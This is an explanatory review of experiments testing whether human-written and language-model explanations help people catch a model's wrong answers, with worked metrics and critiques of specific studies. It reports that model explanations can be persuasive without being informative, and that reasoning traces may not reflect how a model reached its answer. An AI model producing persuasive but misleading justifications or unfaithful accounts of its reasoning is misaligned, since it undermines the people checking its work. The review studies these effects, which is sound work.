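# Do a model's explanations help people check its answers? Experiments with human-written and model-written explanations

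## What checking a model's answer involves, and how help is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually add supporting details to a factual answer and show the working for a sum. This extra text gives people more information to use when they decide whether an answer is right, so one might expect it to help. People now use such answers in medicine, law and research, where the usual safeguard against a model's mistakes is a person who checks the answers. Explanations strengthen that safeguard if they help the person catch errors, but if they only make people more likely to agree, the safeguard is less reliable than it appears.

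Research on explainable AI predates language models and developed around narrow systems that were reliable at one task but opaque to their users. Its aim was to increase users' trust, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recount in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Language models, by contrast, produce fluent reasons for any answer, whether or not it is correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) think they probably do this because of training on human preferences, since people tend to favour longer and more detailed replies.

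### The experiment in outline

A rater is a person who judges whether a model's answer is correct. The rater sees a question and an answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. The experimenter already knows whether it is correct. In the answer-only condition, the rater sees nothing else. In the second condition, the rater also sees a human-written explanation, and in the third, a model-written one. The questions and answers are the same in all three conditions, so any systematic difference in the verdicts comes from the explanations.

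A human-written condition helps show why model-written explanations fail. If model-written explanations don't help raters spot errors but human-written ones do on the same questions, the problem is the model's text, and better text might fix it. If neither kind helps, the problem is more likely the task or the way people read. Many experiments leave out this comparison because of its cost or because they study only the text users already see. Palod and colleagues compare the answer alone with four kinds of model-written text, and *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the answer plus the model's own justification. Neither study tests whether a competent human author would have done better.

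A current case shows why the result may matter. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI placed 722 mathematical manuscripts in a public repository. An unreleased model wrote them after the company gave it roughly 4,000 problems, and they form 372 families of related results, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In the terms of the experiment, the claim that a conjecture holds is the answer, the manuscript is a model-written explanation, and mathematicians are the raters. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also offers formalizations of "many of the proofs" in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results have a complete Lean certificate, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the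 original problems. Somebody has to read the proofs of the remaining results, and OpenAI has acknowledged that proofs without a formal check may contain errors, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Some errors turned up within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error and revised 14 more. The error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two used. Experts can't always use the text, either. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior academic opened the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal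 editor, he would have thrown it away.

### Persuasive, informative, faithful

An explanation is persuasive if raters accept more answers when they see it. It is informative to a checker if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. It is faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrived at its answer. An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others, although people confuse them when they talk about "good explanations". Palod and colleagues describe some of the text they tested as "persuasive but not informative" because raters accepted more answers with it, whether or not the answers were correct.

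Faithfulness causes the most confusion, because so much of what models write looks like a record of thinking. Reasoning models generate a long intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before they answer, and many readers assume it shows how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite work that disputes this, including demonstrations that a model can answer correctly even when its trace means nothing to a human reader. They also point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like a summary of the trace and withhold the original. In their own experiment, DeepSeek R1 supplied the answers, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the after-the-fact explanations without access to how R1 had reached them. Kim and colleagues don't require explanations to be faithful. They define an explanation as a description of why the answer is correct and "not necessarily why the model output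 the answer that it did."

An unfaithful explanation can still help a person check an answer. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 23 and answers 391, having in effect recalled the product. It then explains that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 3 is 51, and that these add up to 391. This misdescribes how the model got the answer, but a rater can confirm each step and so know that the answer is right. If the model had instead answered 381 and written that 17 × 3 is 41, the same kind of explanation would have shown her where the mistake was. In both cases she checks the steps against the rules of arithmetic, so she does not need to know how the model produced the answer.

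In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a Lean formalization attached. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, mathematicians have good grounds to believe the theorem, but they must still check the paper's argument separately, because an argument that differs from the Lean proof could be either right or wrong.

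All this assumes that the rater can follow the steps. A rater who can't has to take the explanation on trust, so its faithfulness matters. If the model guessed, being told so would help her a good deal, while an invented derivation would do harm. Faithfulness also matters to anyone who wants to predict how the model will answer the next question, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a separate research problem called simulatability. But a complete list of the numerical operations inside the model would be perfectly faithful and still useless for checking an answer.

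### Measuring the verdicts

There are four possible outcomes for each item. The rater accepts a right answer or rejects it, and accepts a wrong answer or rejects it. Two rates are enough to describe them. Call H the share of right answers that the rater accepts, and F the rate of false acceptance, the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. If p is the share of right answers in the sample, then

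accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

balanced accuracy = ½ × [H + (1 − F)]

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Balanced accuracy gives the model's right and wrong answers equal weight, however many there are of each, so someone who accepts every answer, rejects every answer or tosses a coin scores 50%.

The measure d′ (read "d prime") comes from signal-detection theory. It assumes that each answer gives the rater a stronger or weaker impression of soundness, and that she accepts the answer if this impression is above some threshold. The impressions made by right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, with right answers making a stronger impression on average. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z of 50% is 0 and z of 84% is about 1. If both curves have the same width, d′ is the distance between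 their peaks in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If she only becomes more lenient, her threshold drops and both H and F rise, but d′ stays the same.

An invented example shows why it matters which measure a study reports. A model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, a rater accepts 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones.

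| | Answer only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers (H) | 70% | 90% |
| False acceptance (F) | 40% | 75% |
| Accuracy when 80 of 100 answers are right | 68% | 77% |
| Accuracy when 60 of 100 answers are right | 66% | 64% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 57.5% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.61 |

With the bare answers, she accepts 56 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, for 68 correct verdicts. With explanations, she accepts 72 right answers and rejects 5 wrong ones, for 77. Her accuracy rises by nine points, but she now accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers, up from 8, and both her balanced accuracy and d′ fall. Accepting all 100 answers without reading anything would have given her even higher accuracy, with 80 correct verdicts. Zhu and colleagues make the same point with a model that is right 90% of the time, where blind acceptance scores 90%. Their metric,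 v_bal, is also based on balancing right and wrong answers.

The apparent benefit of explanations depends on p. In the example, explanations raise the rater's accuracy by 20 points on right answers and lower it by 35 points on wrong ones, so overall accuracy rises only if p exceeds 35/55, or about 64%. If the model were right 60% of the time, a rater with the same habits would seem to do slightly worse with explanations. When p is 50%, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and both fall by 7.5 points.

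Balanced accuracy, too, can fall without any loss of discrimination, when a rater becomes very lenient but can still tell right answers from wrong ones as well as before. In the example, her threshold starts 0.14 standard deviations below the midpoint between the two curves and ends 0.98 below it. With d′ held at 0.78, that shift alone would lower balanced accuracy from 65% to about 60%. Only the last two points or so of the drop come from a loss of discrimination. So the explanations in this example mostly made the rater more willing to accept answers, and slightly reduced her ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. A reader can work this out only if the study reports both rates rather than accuracy alone.

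Palod and colleagues report "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, whereas false acceptance is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. In the example, false acceptance rises from 40% to 75%, but false trust rises only from 12.5% to about 17%, because most of the answers the rater accepts are right anyway. If half the answers were wrong, false trust would rise from 36% to 45%. To measure whether two raters agree with each other, which is a separate question, researchers commonly use kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance.

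### Choices that limit what a study can show

Experimenters can choose what share of the model's answers in their sample are right, and they often set it at 50% or 60%. Palod and colleagues gave each participant eight problems, four with a right answer and four with a wrong one. If the model were nearly perfect, they argue, people who trusted everything would be right most of the time and every kind of explanation would look good. An even split also supplies enough wrong answers to estimate false acceptance, which a realistic sample from a strong model might not. But an even split is less realistic, and this can affect the results. Balanced accuracy does not depend mathematically on the share of right answers, but that share may well change how people judge answers, and so change the rates that go into it. Someone who has met nineteen good answers in a row probably reads the twentieth less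 suspiciously than someone who has just caught three mistakes. An experiment at 50% is therefore a fair test of whether a text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but a weaker guide to how many errors they would accept in ordinary use.

A study's result also depends on whether its raters could have judged the answers without the explanation. Palod and colleagues wanted raters who could not, so they gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance examination for India's engineering institutes. These graduates know enough to engage with an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Before each answer, they said whether they knew the solution at once, might find it given time, or could not solve it. Zhu and colleagues instead tested 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test, using competition mathematics of medium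 difficulty. The students judged 83.6% of the items correctly from the answer alone and 80.9% with the model's justification. With about 150 verdicts in each condition, this gap could easily be chance, but a large benefit is hard to find when people already do so well. Language models that rated the same items without room to reason improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when given the justification. The contrast is suggestive, but the sampling exaggerates it, because the researchers deliberately drew half the items from cases where such quick model judgments had failed, which pulls the baseline down towards 50%.

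Checking an answer also depends on what outside evidence people can access. In the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, participants could open the sources that ChatGPT cited but could not run their own searches. The findings may not apply to people who have a search engine, or to people who have only the model's text.

Paying participants for correct verdicts gives them a reason to read before they judge. Without any payment, it is hard to know whether an explanation failed to help or nobody read it. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues received $3.00, plus $0.25 for each correct verdict, up to $2.00. This incentive was modest, because a person who accepted all eight answers unread would still earn $1.00 of the bonus, and perfect judgment would earn only $1.00 more for about twenty minutes' work. The flat rate also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct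 one as equally bad, which few people would do if the question concerned a drug dose.

Finally, an experimenter can show each rater one condition or several. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, so nobody could compare a bare answer with an explained one. Four of the eight problems were the same for everybody, which keeps differences in difficulty out of the comparison, and the other four varied so that the result would not rest on a handful of questions. The weakness of such a design is that each condition gets few verdicts. Here, 25 people judging eight problems each gave 200 verdicts per condition, 100 of them on wrong answers. Even if every verdict were independent, two conditions would have to differ by about 14 percentage points in false acceptance before chance became an unlikely explanation.

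Showing each rater several conditions requires fewer people, because each rater serves as their own baseline. Kim and colleagues had 308 participants and varied within each person whether the answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Zhu and colleagues gave every student eight bare answers and eight with justifications, in mixed order, and never repeated an item. However, a bare answer may look suspiciously thin to someone who has just read a well-argued one. This contrast may make the gap between conditions wider than it would be for people who see only one kind of answer.

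## Experiments that set human-written explanations against model-written ones

Few experiments give some raters explanations written by a person and others explanations written by a language model. The two that come closest had different results. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, found that neither kind made a significant difference to how well people judged answers to reading questions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that on logic questions a model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, while expert-written ones raised it by 7. Models may have overtaken people as explainers between the two studies, but these experiments can't show that, mainly because the people and the models had to write different things.

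### Reading questions and an early ChatGPT

Pafla and colleagues took their questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase in a short accompanying passage. The model's answers came from BERT, an older language model much smaller than those behind today's chatbots. One question asks what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The title in the passage is Khagan, but BERT chose "founder of the Yuan dynasty" from later in the same sentence. Raters saw the whole passage, which was between 125 and 175 words long, so they could check the answer by reading it.

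The researchers first asked 40 people to answer four questions each and explain why their answers were correct, either in writing or by highlighting words in the passage. This produced 82 texts and 74 sets of highlights. Most of the texts explained very little, with 60 of the 82 copying or paraphrasing a sentence from the passage. Seven were irrelevant or incomplete, and nine defended a wrong answer because the writer had misunderstood the passage. Only six cleared up something confusing or contrasted the right answer with a tempting wrong one. For example, one question asked for the upper range of annual fees for non-boarding pupils at British public schools. A writer who had answered £21,000 pointed out that the £27,000 also mentioned in the passage was for boarders.

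Another 136 people then judged eight answers each, four right and four wrong. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine conditions and told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI, but not that half the answers were wrong.

In five of the conditions, raters saw a passage with words highlighted by a person, words highlighted by one of two automatic methods, only the answer highlighted, or no highlighting. The automatic methods, integrated gradients and a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), work backwards from the model's output and score each word of the passage by how much it contributed to that output. The researchers highlighted only the 15 highest-scoring words because people had highlighted about 15 on average.

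In the other four conditions, one group read a human-written text, a second read a text by ChatGPT, a third read a supporting sentence taken from the passage, and a fourth had no explanation. The human text was one of the rare real explanations when BERT's answer was right, and one of the misunderstandings when it was wrong. ChatGPT received the passage, the question and BERT's answer, with the instruction to explain in one or two sentences why the answer was correct, so it had to justify BERT's wrong answers too.

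| Condition | Correct verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlighting questions** | | |
| No highlighting | 95 of 120 | 79.2% |
| Answer highlighted | 86 of 120 | 71.7% |
| Human highlighting | 92 of 128 | 71.9% |
| LRP variant | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 | 80.8% |
| **Text questions** | | |
| No explanation | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |
| Sentence from the passage | 81 of 120 | 67.5% |
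| Human text | 92 of 120 | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT text | 81 of 120 | 67.5% |

The highlighting and text conditions used different questions, so scores can't be compared between the two halves of the table. Within each half, the conditions did not differ significantly in chi-squared tests (χ² = 5.08 with 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.28, for highlighting; χ² = 3.43 with 3 degrees of freedom, p = 0.33, for text). People with a plain passage scored seven points higher than those with human highlighting, and people with no explanation scored five points higher than those who read ChatGPT's text.

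These gaps aren't evidence that explanations did harm. With 120 verdicts per condition, any gap below about 11 points could be chance, including the nine-point lead of human text over ChatGPT's. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was underpowered, and cite a meta-analysis that found effects as small as 0.07 standard deviations when researchers added explanations to a model's advice.

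Across all nine conditions, raters accepted 515 of 544 right answers (95%) and 261 of 544 wrong ones (48%). Raters who trusted the AI more judged fewer answers correctly (r = −0.38), as did those who were more satisfied with the explanations (r = −0.25) or found them more helpful (r = −0.26). The design probably accounts for much of these correlations. Half the answers were wrong and raters accepted nearly all the right ones, so suspicion helped them reject wrong answers and rarely made them reject right ones. With a more accurate model, the correlations might have been weaker or changed sign.

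The highlights from integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness, yet the people who saw them scored highest. Pafla and colleagues speculate that unhelpful highlights made people read the passage more closely, and this group did take longer than the group that saw human highlights. But they also scored within two points of people who saw no highlights, so they may have ignored the highlights and just read the text.

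The study's evidence about model-written explanations is now dated. It tested explanations that an early ChatGPT wrote when told to defend a weaker model's answers, half of which were wrong. The people reading them could look up the evidence themselves.

### Logic questions and GPT-5

Cohen and colleagues used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each presents a short argument and four possible answers to a question about its logic. Eighty people answered ten questions each and earned 10 shekels per correct answer. Everyone saw which option GPT-5 had chosen. Twenty people saw nothing else, 20 also saw GPT-5's explanation, 20 also saw an expert-written one, and 20 also saw the probability GPT-5 gave each option. The researchers chose fairly hard questions and made sure that GPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four.

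Participants chose their own answer from the four options rather than simply accepting or rejecting GPT-5's. When GPT-5 was right, they could score only by choosing the same option. Scoring when it was wrong required error recovery, which meant rejecting its answer and finding the right one. The results for the four groups follow, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| What participants saw | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
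|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% (75 of 120) | 27.5% (22 of 80) | 48.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% (82 of 120) | 36.2% (29 of 80) | 55.5% |
| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% (107 of 120) | 47.5% (38 of 80) | 72.5% |
| GPT-5's probabilities | 55.0% (66 of 120) | 35.0% (28 of 80) | 47.0% |

Because six answers in ten were right, the last column follows from the other two:

accuracy = 0.6 × agreement with right answers + 0.4 × error recovery

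GPT-5's explanation: 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%

Expert explanation: 0.6 × 68.3% + 0.4 × 36.2% = 55.5%

Answer only: 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 48.5%

GPT-5's probabilities: 0.6 × 55.0% + 0.4 × 35.0% = 47.0%

GPT-5's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points compared with showing the answer alone. Of those points, 16 came from people agreeing with more of its right answers and 8 from people correcting more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had merely persuaded people, agreement would still have risen, but people would have corrected fewer of the wrong answers.

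Even so, participants failed to correct more than half of GPT-5's errors. Some may have rejected GPT-5's answer and then picked another wrong option, so false acceptance was at most 52.5% with GPT-5's explanations and at most 72.5% with the answer alone.

People who read GPT-5's explanations were also the only group to outperform GPT-5 itself, with 72.5% accuracy against its 60%. But if they kept accepting its correct answers and correcting its wrong ones at the same rates, they would outperform it only if its accuracy was below about 81%.

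It is also odd that people who saw only the bare answer rejected more than a third of GPT-5's right answers. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 28 participants similarly wrote that they had submitted a different answer from the model's when it gave no explanation, and one said that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Some of the benefit of GPT-5's explanations may have come from removing people's suspicion of bare answers, which almost any text might do. It can't have been a large part, though, because the expert explanations raised agreement with right answers by only six points.

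The probabilities did not help, likely because GPT-5 tended to give its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not that answer was right. The researchers had asked GPT-5 for these numbers in the chat window and could not derive them from its internal scores.

### How firm the LSAT result is

Cohen and colleagues compared the four groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all participants by score and checks whether the groups' ranks differ more than would be expected by chance. They report the same result, H(3) = 22.30, for both error recovery and accuracy. Two different measures would rarely match to four digits, so one of the results is probably a copying mistake.

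The H of 22.30 almost certainly belongs to accuracy rather than error recovery. Participants recovered from 22, 29, 38 and 28 errors out of 80 in the four groups, and an ordinary chi-squared test on these counts gives about 7.0 (p = 0.07). For accuracy, the counts are 97, 111, 145 and 94 out of 200, and the same test gives about 33 (p far below 0.001). This check is rough because it treats several answers from one person as if they came from different people. But for error recovery to produce an H of 22.30, participants within each group would have had to correct almost exactly the same number of errors as one another, which is very unlikely.

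The gain in accuracy therefore looks solid, at least for these questions. Accuracy was 17 points higher with GPT-5's explanations than with the expert ones, give or take about 9 points. The evidence for a gain in catching errors is weaker. People corrected nine more errors with GPT-5's explanations than with the expert ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They corrected 16 more than with the answer alone, which probably isn't chance, though the evidence would look weaker after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate beforehand how many participants they needed.

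All the participants answered the same ten questions, so the study's findings about error recovery depend on four mistakes by GPT-5. Recruiting more people would not have helped. If GPT-5's text happened to give away the right option on one or two of those four questions, error recovery would be high for a reason that might not apply to its other mistakes.

The LSAT study also had no unaided group, unlike one of the visual-puzzle experiments in the same paper. Its results therefore can't show whether people who saw only GPT-5's answer did better or worse than they would have alone.

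### Where the expert explanations came from

Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations from an earlier experiment that Bansal, Wu and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020).

Bansal and colleagues took 20 questions from a commercial LSAT preparation book. The book explains only the right answers, and one of the researchers cut each explanation to at most two sentences. The team then made up a logical supporting argument for each wrong option, matching the book-based explanations in tone and length. So when GPT-5 chose a wrong option six years later, the "expert explanation" beside it was a researcher's argument for an answer they knew was wrong.

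The original experiment tested whether people and an AI could do better together than either could alone. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model in the BERT family, which answered 65% of the 20 questions correctly. People working alone in a pilot scored 67%. The main study had five groups of about 100 people each. The first group worked unaided, and the second saw RoBERTa's answer with a confidence score. The third also saw the expert text for that answer, and the fourth saw expert texts for RoBERTa's top two options. The fifth saw one text or two, depending on how confident RoBERTa was.

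Every group with help from RoBERTa did better than the people working alone and better than RoBERTa. The answer and confidence score alone raised accuracy by about 20% relative to unaided people. The expert texts added nothing detectable (p = 0.64 for a single text and 0.87 for the variable number), and two texts were no better than one (p = 0.68). A single text made people more accurate when RoBERTa was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Kim and colleagues later found the same pattern with explanations from a modern language model.

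Few participants seem to have used the LSAT explanations to check the AI's reasoning. When the researchers categorized participants' own accounts of how they had worked, only 2% of those from the LSAT task described doing this, compared with 17% from a simpler task about product reviews. Checking a logical argument takes effort, and a reader who already has a plausible answer may not think it worth doing.

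Bansal and colleagues also compared human and machine highlighting directly in their review task. Participants decided whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with advice from a model that was right 84% of the time. For some participants, an automatic method called LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the model most. For others, one of the researchers had chosen a short, convincing phrase to highlight for each side. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between human and machine highlights for beers (p = 0.19) or for books (p = 0.43). With about 100 people per condition, this test was much larger than Pafla and colleagues' test of highlights, and its result is consistent with theirs.

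In the LSAT study by Cohen and colleagues, the expert texts again had little effect. They raised accuracy by seven points over the bare answer, a difference that could be due to chance with groups of 20. GPT-5's explanations beat the expert texts, but those texts had helped so little that the result is less impressive than the word "expert" suggests.

Reusing the texts also makes the lack of an unaided group a bigger problem. The ten questions presumably came from the same 20, since the expert texts were written for those. Pilot participants had answered 67% of the full set correctly without help, yet people who saw GPT-5's answer without an explanation got only 48.5% of the ten right. Cohen and colleagues picked hard questions, and the participants came from a different population, so the lower score doesn't show that GPT-5's answers misled anyone. An unaided group would have shown whether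 they did.

### Writing an explanation for someone else's mistake

A person explaining a model's right answer can write what she believes, but she can do this for a wrong answer only if she has made the same mistake as the model. Experimenters who want human-written explanations for a model's errors therefore have to find people who share those errors or ask people to write something they don't believe.

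Pafla and colleagues chose the first way, which has the advantage that the writers believed what they wrote. But sincere mistakes are rare, with only nine misunderstandings among the 82 texts, and people don't always make the same mistakes as machines. In the human-text condition, the wrong answers came from the people who wrote the explanations, while ChatGPT's explanations supported wrong answers from BERT. Pafla and colleagues note that these answers could differ. Human text may have scored nine points higher partly because human errors were easier to spot in these passages. The people who misunderstood were also poor readers, at least on that question. If this showed in their writing, raters had a clue that a model's fluent text would not have given them.

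Bansal and colleagues asked people to argue for answers they didn't believe. This method can produce a text for any option on any question, so Cohen and colleagues could reuse the texts for a model that did not yet exist when the researchers wrote them. These texts mainly test how far a competent advocate can mislead people. They are a weaker test of how much a knowledgeable person could help a rater, which is what many readers will take a comparison with "experts" to mean. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the most convincing explanation might be a poor choice, and argued that explanations should help people notice when the AI's reasoning has gone wrong.

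If an expert instead commented honestly on the model's answer, the experiment would measure the value of a second opinion, because an expert who spotted an error would say so and the rater would only have to believe her. And if experts could comment on every answer, raters would hardly be needed. Journalists who write fact-checks are in a more natural position, because they explain verdicts they reached themselves.

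GPT-5 had a different task from any of these writers. The prompt asked it to describe each of the four options in one or two sentences, say how each related to the argument, and give its confidence that each was correct, without assigning it an answer to defend. Participants saw its text unedited, so on the four questions it got wrong, they apparently also read a short account of the right option. Cohen and colleagues say the other group saw "an expert-written rationale", which suggests a single argument for GPT-5's choice. If so, on those questions that group read only a case for the wrong answer, while the GPT-5 group read about all four options. This alone could explain a difference in error recovery, especially as Palod and colleagues found that only text arguing both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

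ChatGPT, by contrast, was given an answer and told to explain why it was correct, as Bansal's researchers were. The human writers in the ChatGPT study explained their own answers. So in both experiments, people did better with text from the writer who had chosen the answer than with text from the writer who had to defend a given one. This suggests that choosing the answer may matter, though there are only two cases and one of the results could be due to chance. That idea fits the results at least as well as the idea that models became better explainers than people.

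### Length, style and fit

The human and model texts also differed in length. In the LSAT study, the expert explanations were at most two sentences long, while GPT-5 wrote one or two sentences on each of four options, so its text was probably several times as long. Some of its advantage may come from the extra information, and some from the impression of thoroughness that longer text gives. But ChatGPT's texts in the SQuAD study were also longer than the human ones and did no better, and raters trusted them significantly less than a sentence taken from the passage. Pafla and colleagues matched human and machine highlighting at about 15 words, and experimenters could set a similar limit for written explanations.

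Human and model explanations are harder to match in style. Pafla and colleagues asked ChatGPT for an "instructional tone", while the human texts were notes by people paid for 15 minutes' work. Raters who are told that an AI wrote all the explanations can't favour one because a person wrote it, but they can still respond to how confident or polished it sounds.

How well an explanation fits the answer beside it also matters. GPT-5 explained its own choice, while ChatGPT explained BERT's. The researchers wrote the expert explanations to support options that no particular model had chosen at the time. A poor fit can help a rater by showing that something is wrong, or it can make her doubt a correct answer.

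Experimenters can vary tone and fit deliberately. In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues had people identify birds from photographs, first alone and then with a model's suggestion and a one-sentence explanation. They counted an explanation as correct if it accurately described the species the model had named, even if that species was wrong. For example, if the model called some other bird an "American Goldfinch", an accurate description of a goldfinch counted as correct. Each person saw all four combinations of right or wrong suggestion and right or wrong explanation three times, once with confident words such as "definitely" and "clearly", once with tentative ones such as "might be" and "appears to be", and once in a neutral tone. The explanations were all machine-generated, but the same design would work with human-written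 ones.

Differences between the tasks may account for some of the disagreement between the SQuAD and LSAT results. A SQuAD answer is a phrase in a passage that the rater can read in a minute, and the best explanation may be to point to the right sentence, as most of the human writers did. The hard part of an LSAT question is the reasoning, so a text that goes through the options can do some of that reasoning for the reader. In one version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues suggest that such a text lets readers check a chain of logic instead of constructing it. That would also explain why a model's explanations brought no comparable gain on their visual puzzles.

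An experimenter could test whether the author or the assignment made the difference by swapping the instructions on the same LSAT questions. GPT-5 would write two sentences defending a given option, and people who know the test well would write a sentence or two about every option without naming the right one. If GPT-5's text still led by 17 points when GPT-5 and the people had the same assignment and word limit, it would be hard to attribute the lead to anything except the writing.

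## Explanations people like and explanations that help them answer

In many studies of explanations, people don't judge a model's answers. Instead, they choose between two explanations or rate one, or they answer a question, read an explanation and answer again. Preferences and ratings only show whether people like an explanation, while a changed answer shows that it contained something they could use. Neither shows whether an explanation helps people notice a model's errors, because readers would have to see a wrong answer and be able to reject it. Most of these studies show readers the correct answer or no answer at all.

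### What readers preferred in 2021

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations by GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, with ones written by crowdworkers for three public datasets. For two of these, CoS-E and ECQA, crowdworkers explained the answers to the same multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and those writing for ECQA also had to say why the other options were wrong. For the third, e-SNLI, they explained why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

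For 250 items from each dataset, three readers saw the question, the correct answer and two explanations, one by GPT-3 and one written by a human, and said which they preferred. GPT-3 needed examples of explained answers to imitate, and the choice of examples made a large difference. The researchers first used crowdworkers' explanations as examples, then wrote better ones themselves. Finally, they had GPT-3 write five explanations per item and trained a second model to pick the one people would find most acceptable. The table gives the share of preferences for GPT-3's explanations, then the share for the human-written ones. The rest were ties.

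| Human-written text from | Crowdworkers' examples | Researchers' examples | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% / 20.3% | 78.9% / 7.2% | 93.5% / 2.9% |
| ECQA | 34.4% / 52.7% | 45.7% / 44.5% | 70.1% / 19.9% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% / 63.6% | 40.7% / 49.6% | 43.2% / 49.9% |

So in 2021 a model could already match or beat paid crowdworkers on two of the three datasets. But CoS-E is a weak baseline, with many ungrammatical entries, and readers often disagreed about the other datasets. In the last ECQA comparison, their agreement was only 0.05 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. Readers leaned towards GPT-3 overall, but they hardly agreed on which of its explanations were better.

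Being preferred to a crowdworker's text is also a weak test of an explanation's quality. When Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether each explanation was acceptable on its own, all three readers said yes to only 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for the everyday questions and 31.5% of those for the sentence pairs. With five attempts per item, at least one explanation passed for 79.5% of the questions and 51.2% of the sentence pairs, but somebody still has to pick out the acceptable one.

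Whether readers found an explanation acceptable barely correlated with whether it contained new information (0.05) and correlated more with good grammar (0.31). Readers thought ECQA's explanations offered more new information than GPT-3's and supported the answer better, but they found GPT-3's acceptable more often. They often marked ECQA's down for including too much, possibly because its writers also argued against the other options. Raters who have to decide whether an answer is right may need those arguments most, though the arguments are of little use to readers who already know the right answer.

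The filter model provides more evidence that style mattered. A version that saw the explanations but not the questions or answers still picked an acceptable explanation for about half of the everyday questions, compared with 60% for the full version and 31% for random picking. Without the question, it could not tell whether an explanation supported the answer, so some of what readers liked must have been fluency and plausibility.

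Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct answer to every question and asked it only to explain that answer, because readers in their pilot studies rated explanations lower when they disagreed with the answer. This reduced the effect of disagreement on the ratings, but it also meant that readers never saw GPT-3 explain a wrong answer. GPT-3 explained the correct answer about equally well when it would have chosen a different one itself. A good explanation therefore did not indicate that GPT-3 could have answered the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues advised against using its explanations in practice until researchers understood why.

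### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation leaks the answer if a reader can tell from it which answer is meant, whether or not it supports that answer. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CoS-E. The question is where one will find a cheap book, and the options are a bookstore, a classroom, a discount store, a school room and a bedside table. The whole explanation is "discount shop retail shop". Anyone can match this to the discount store, but it gives no reason to look there.

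To measure leakage, the researchers showed people the explanation and the five options but hid the question, and let them answer that they couldn't tell. The majority picked the right option for 43 of 100 CoS-E explanations and 78 of 100 ECQA explanations, compared with about 20 of 100 expected from random guessing.

Leaking explanations can still be informative. On another 120 questions, readers said whether each explanation gave the answer away and whether it added background knowledge that would help someone answer. By majority vote, 83.3% of the ECQA explanations leaked the answer, but 85.8% added knowledge. For CoS-E the figures were 43.3% and 30.0%. One of the researchers then sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand and was harsher:

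| | Adds knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer | 82 (6.7%) | 547 (44.8%) |
| Doesn't leak it | 59 (4.8%) | 533 (43.7%) |

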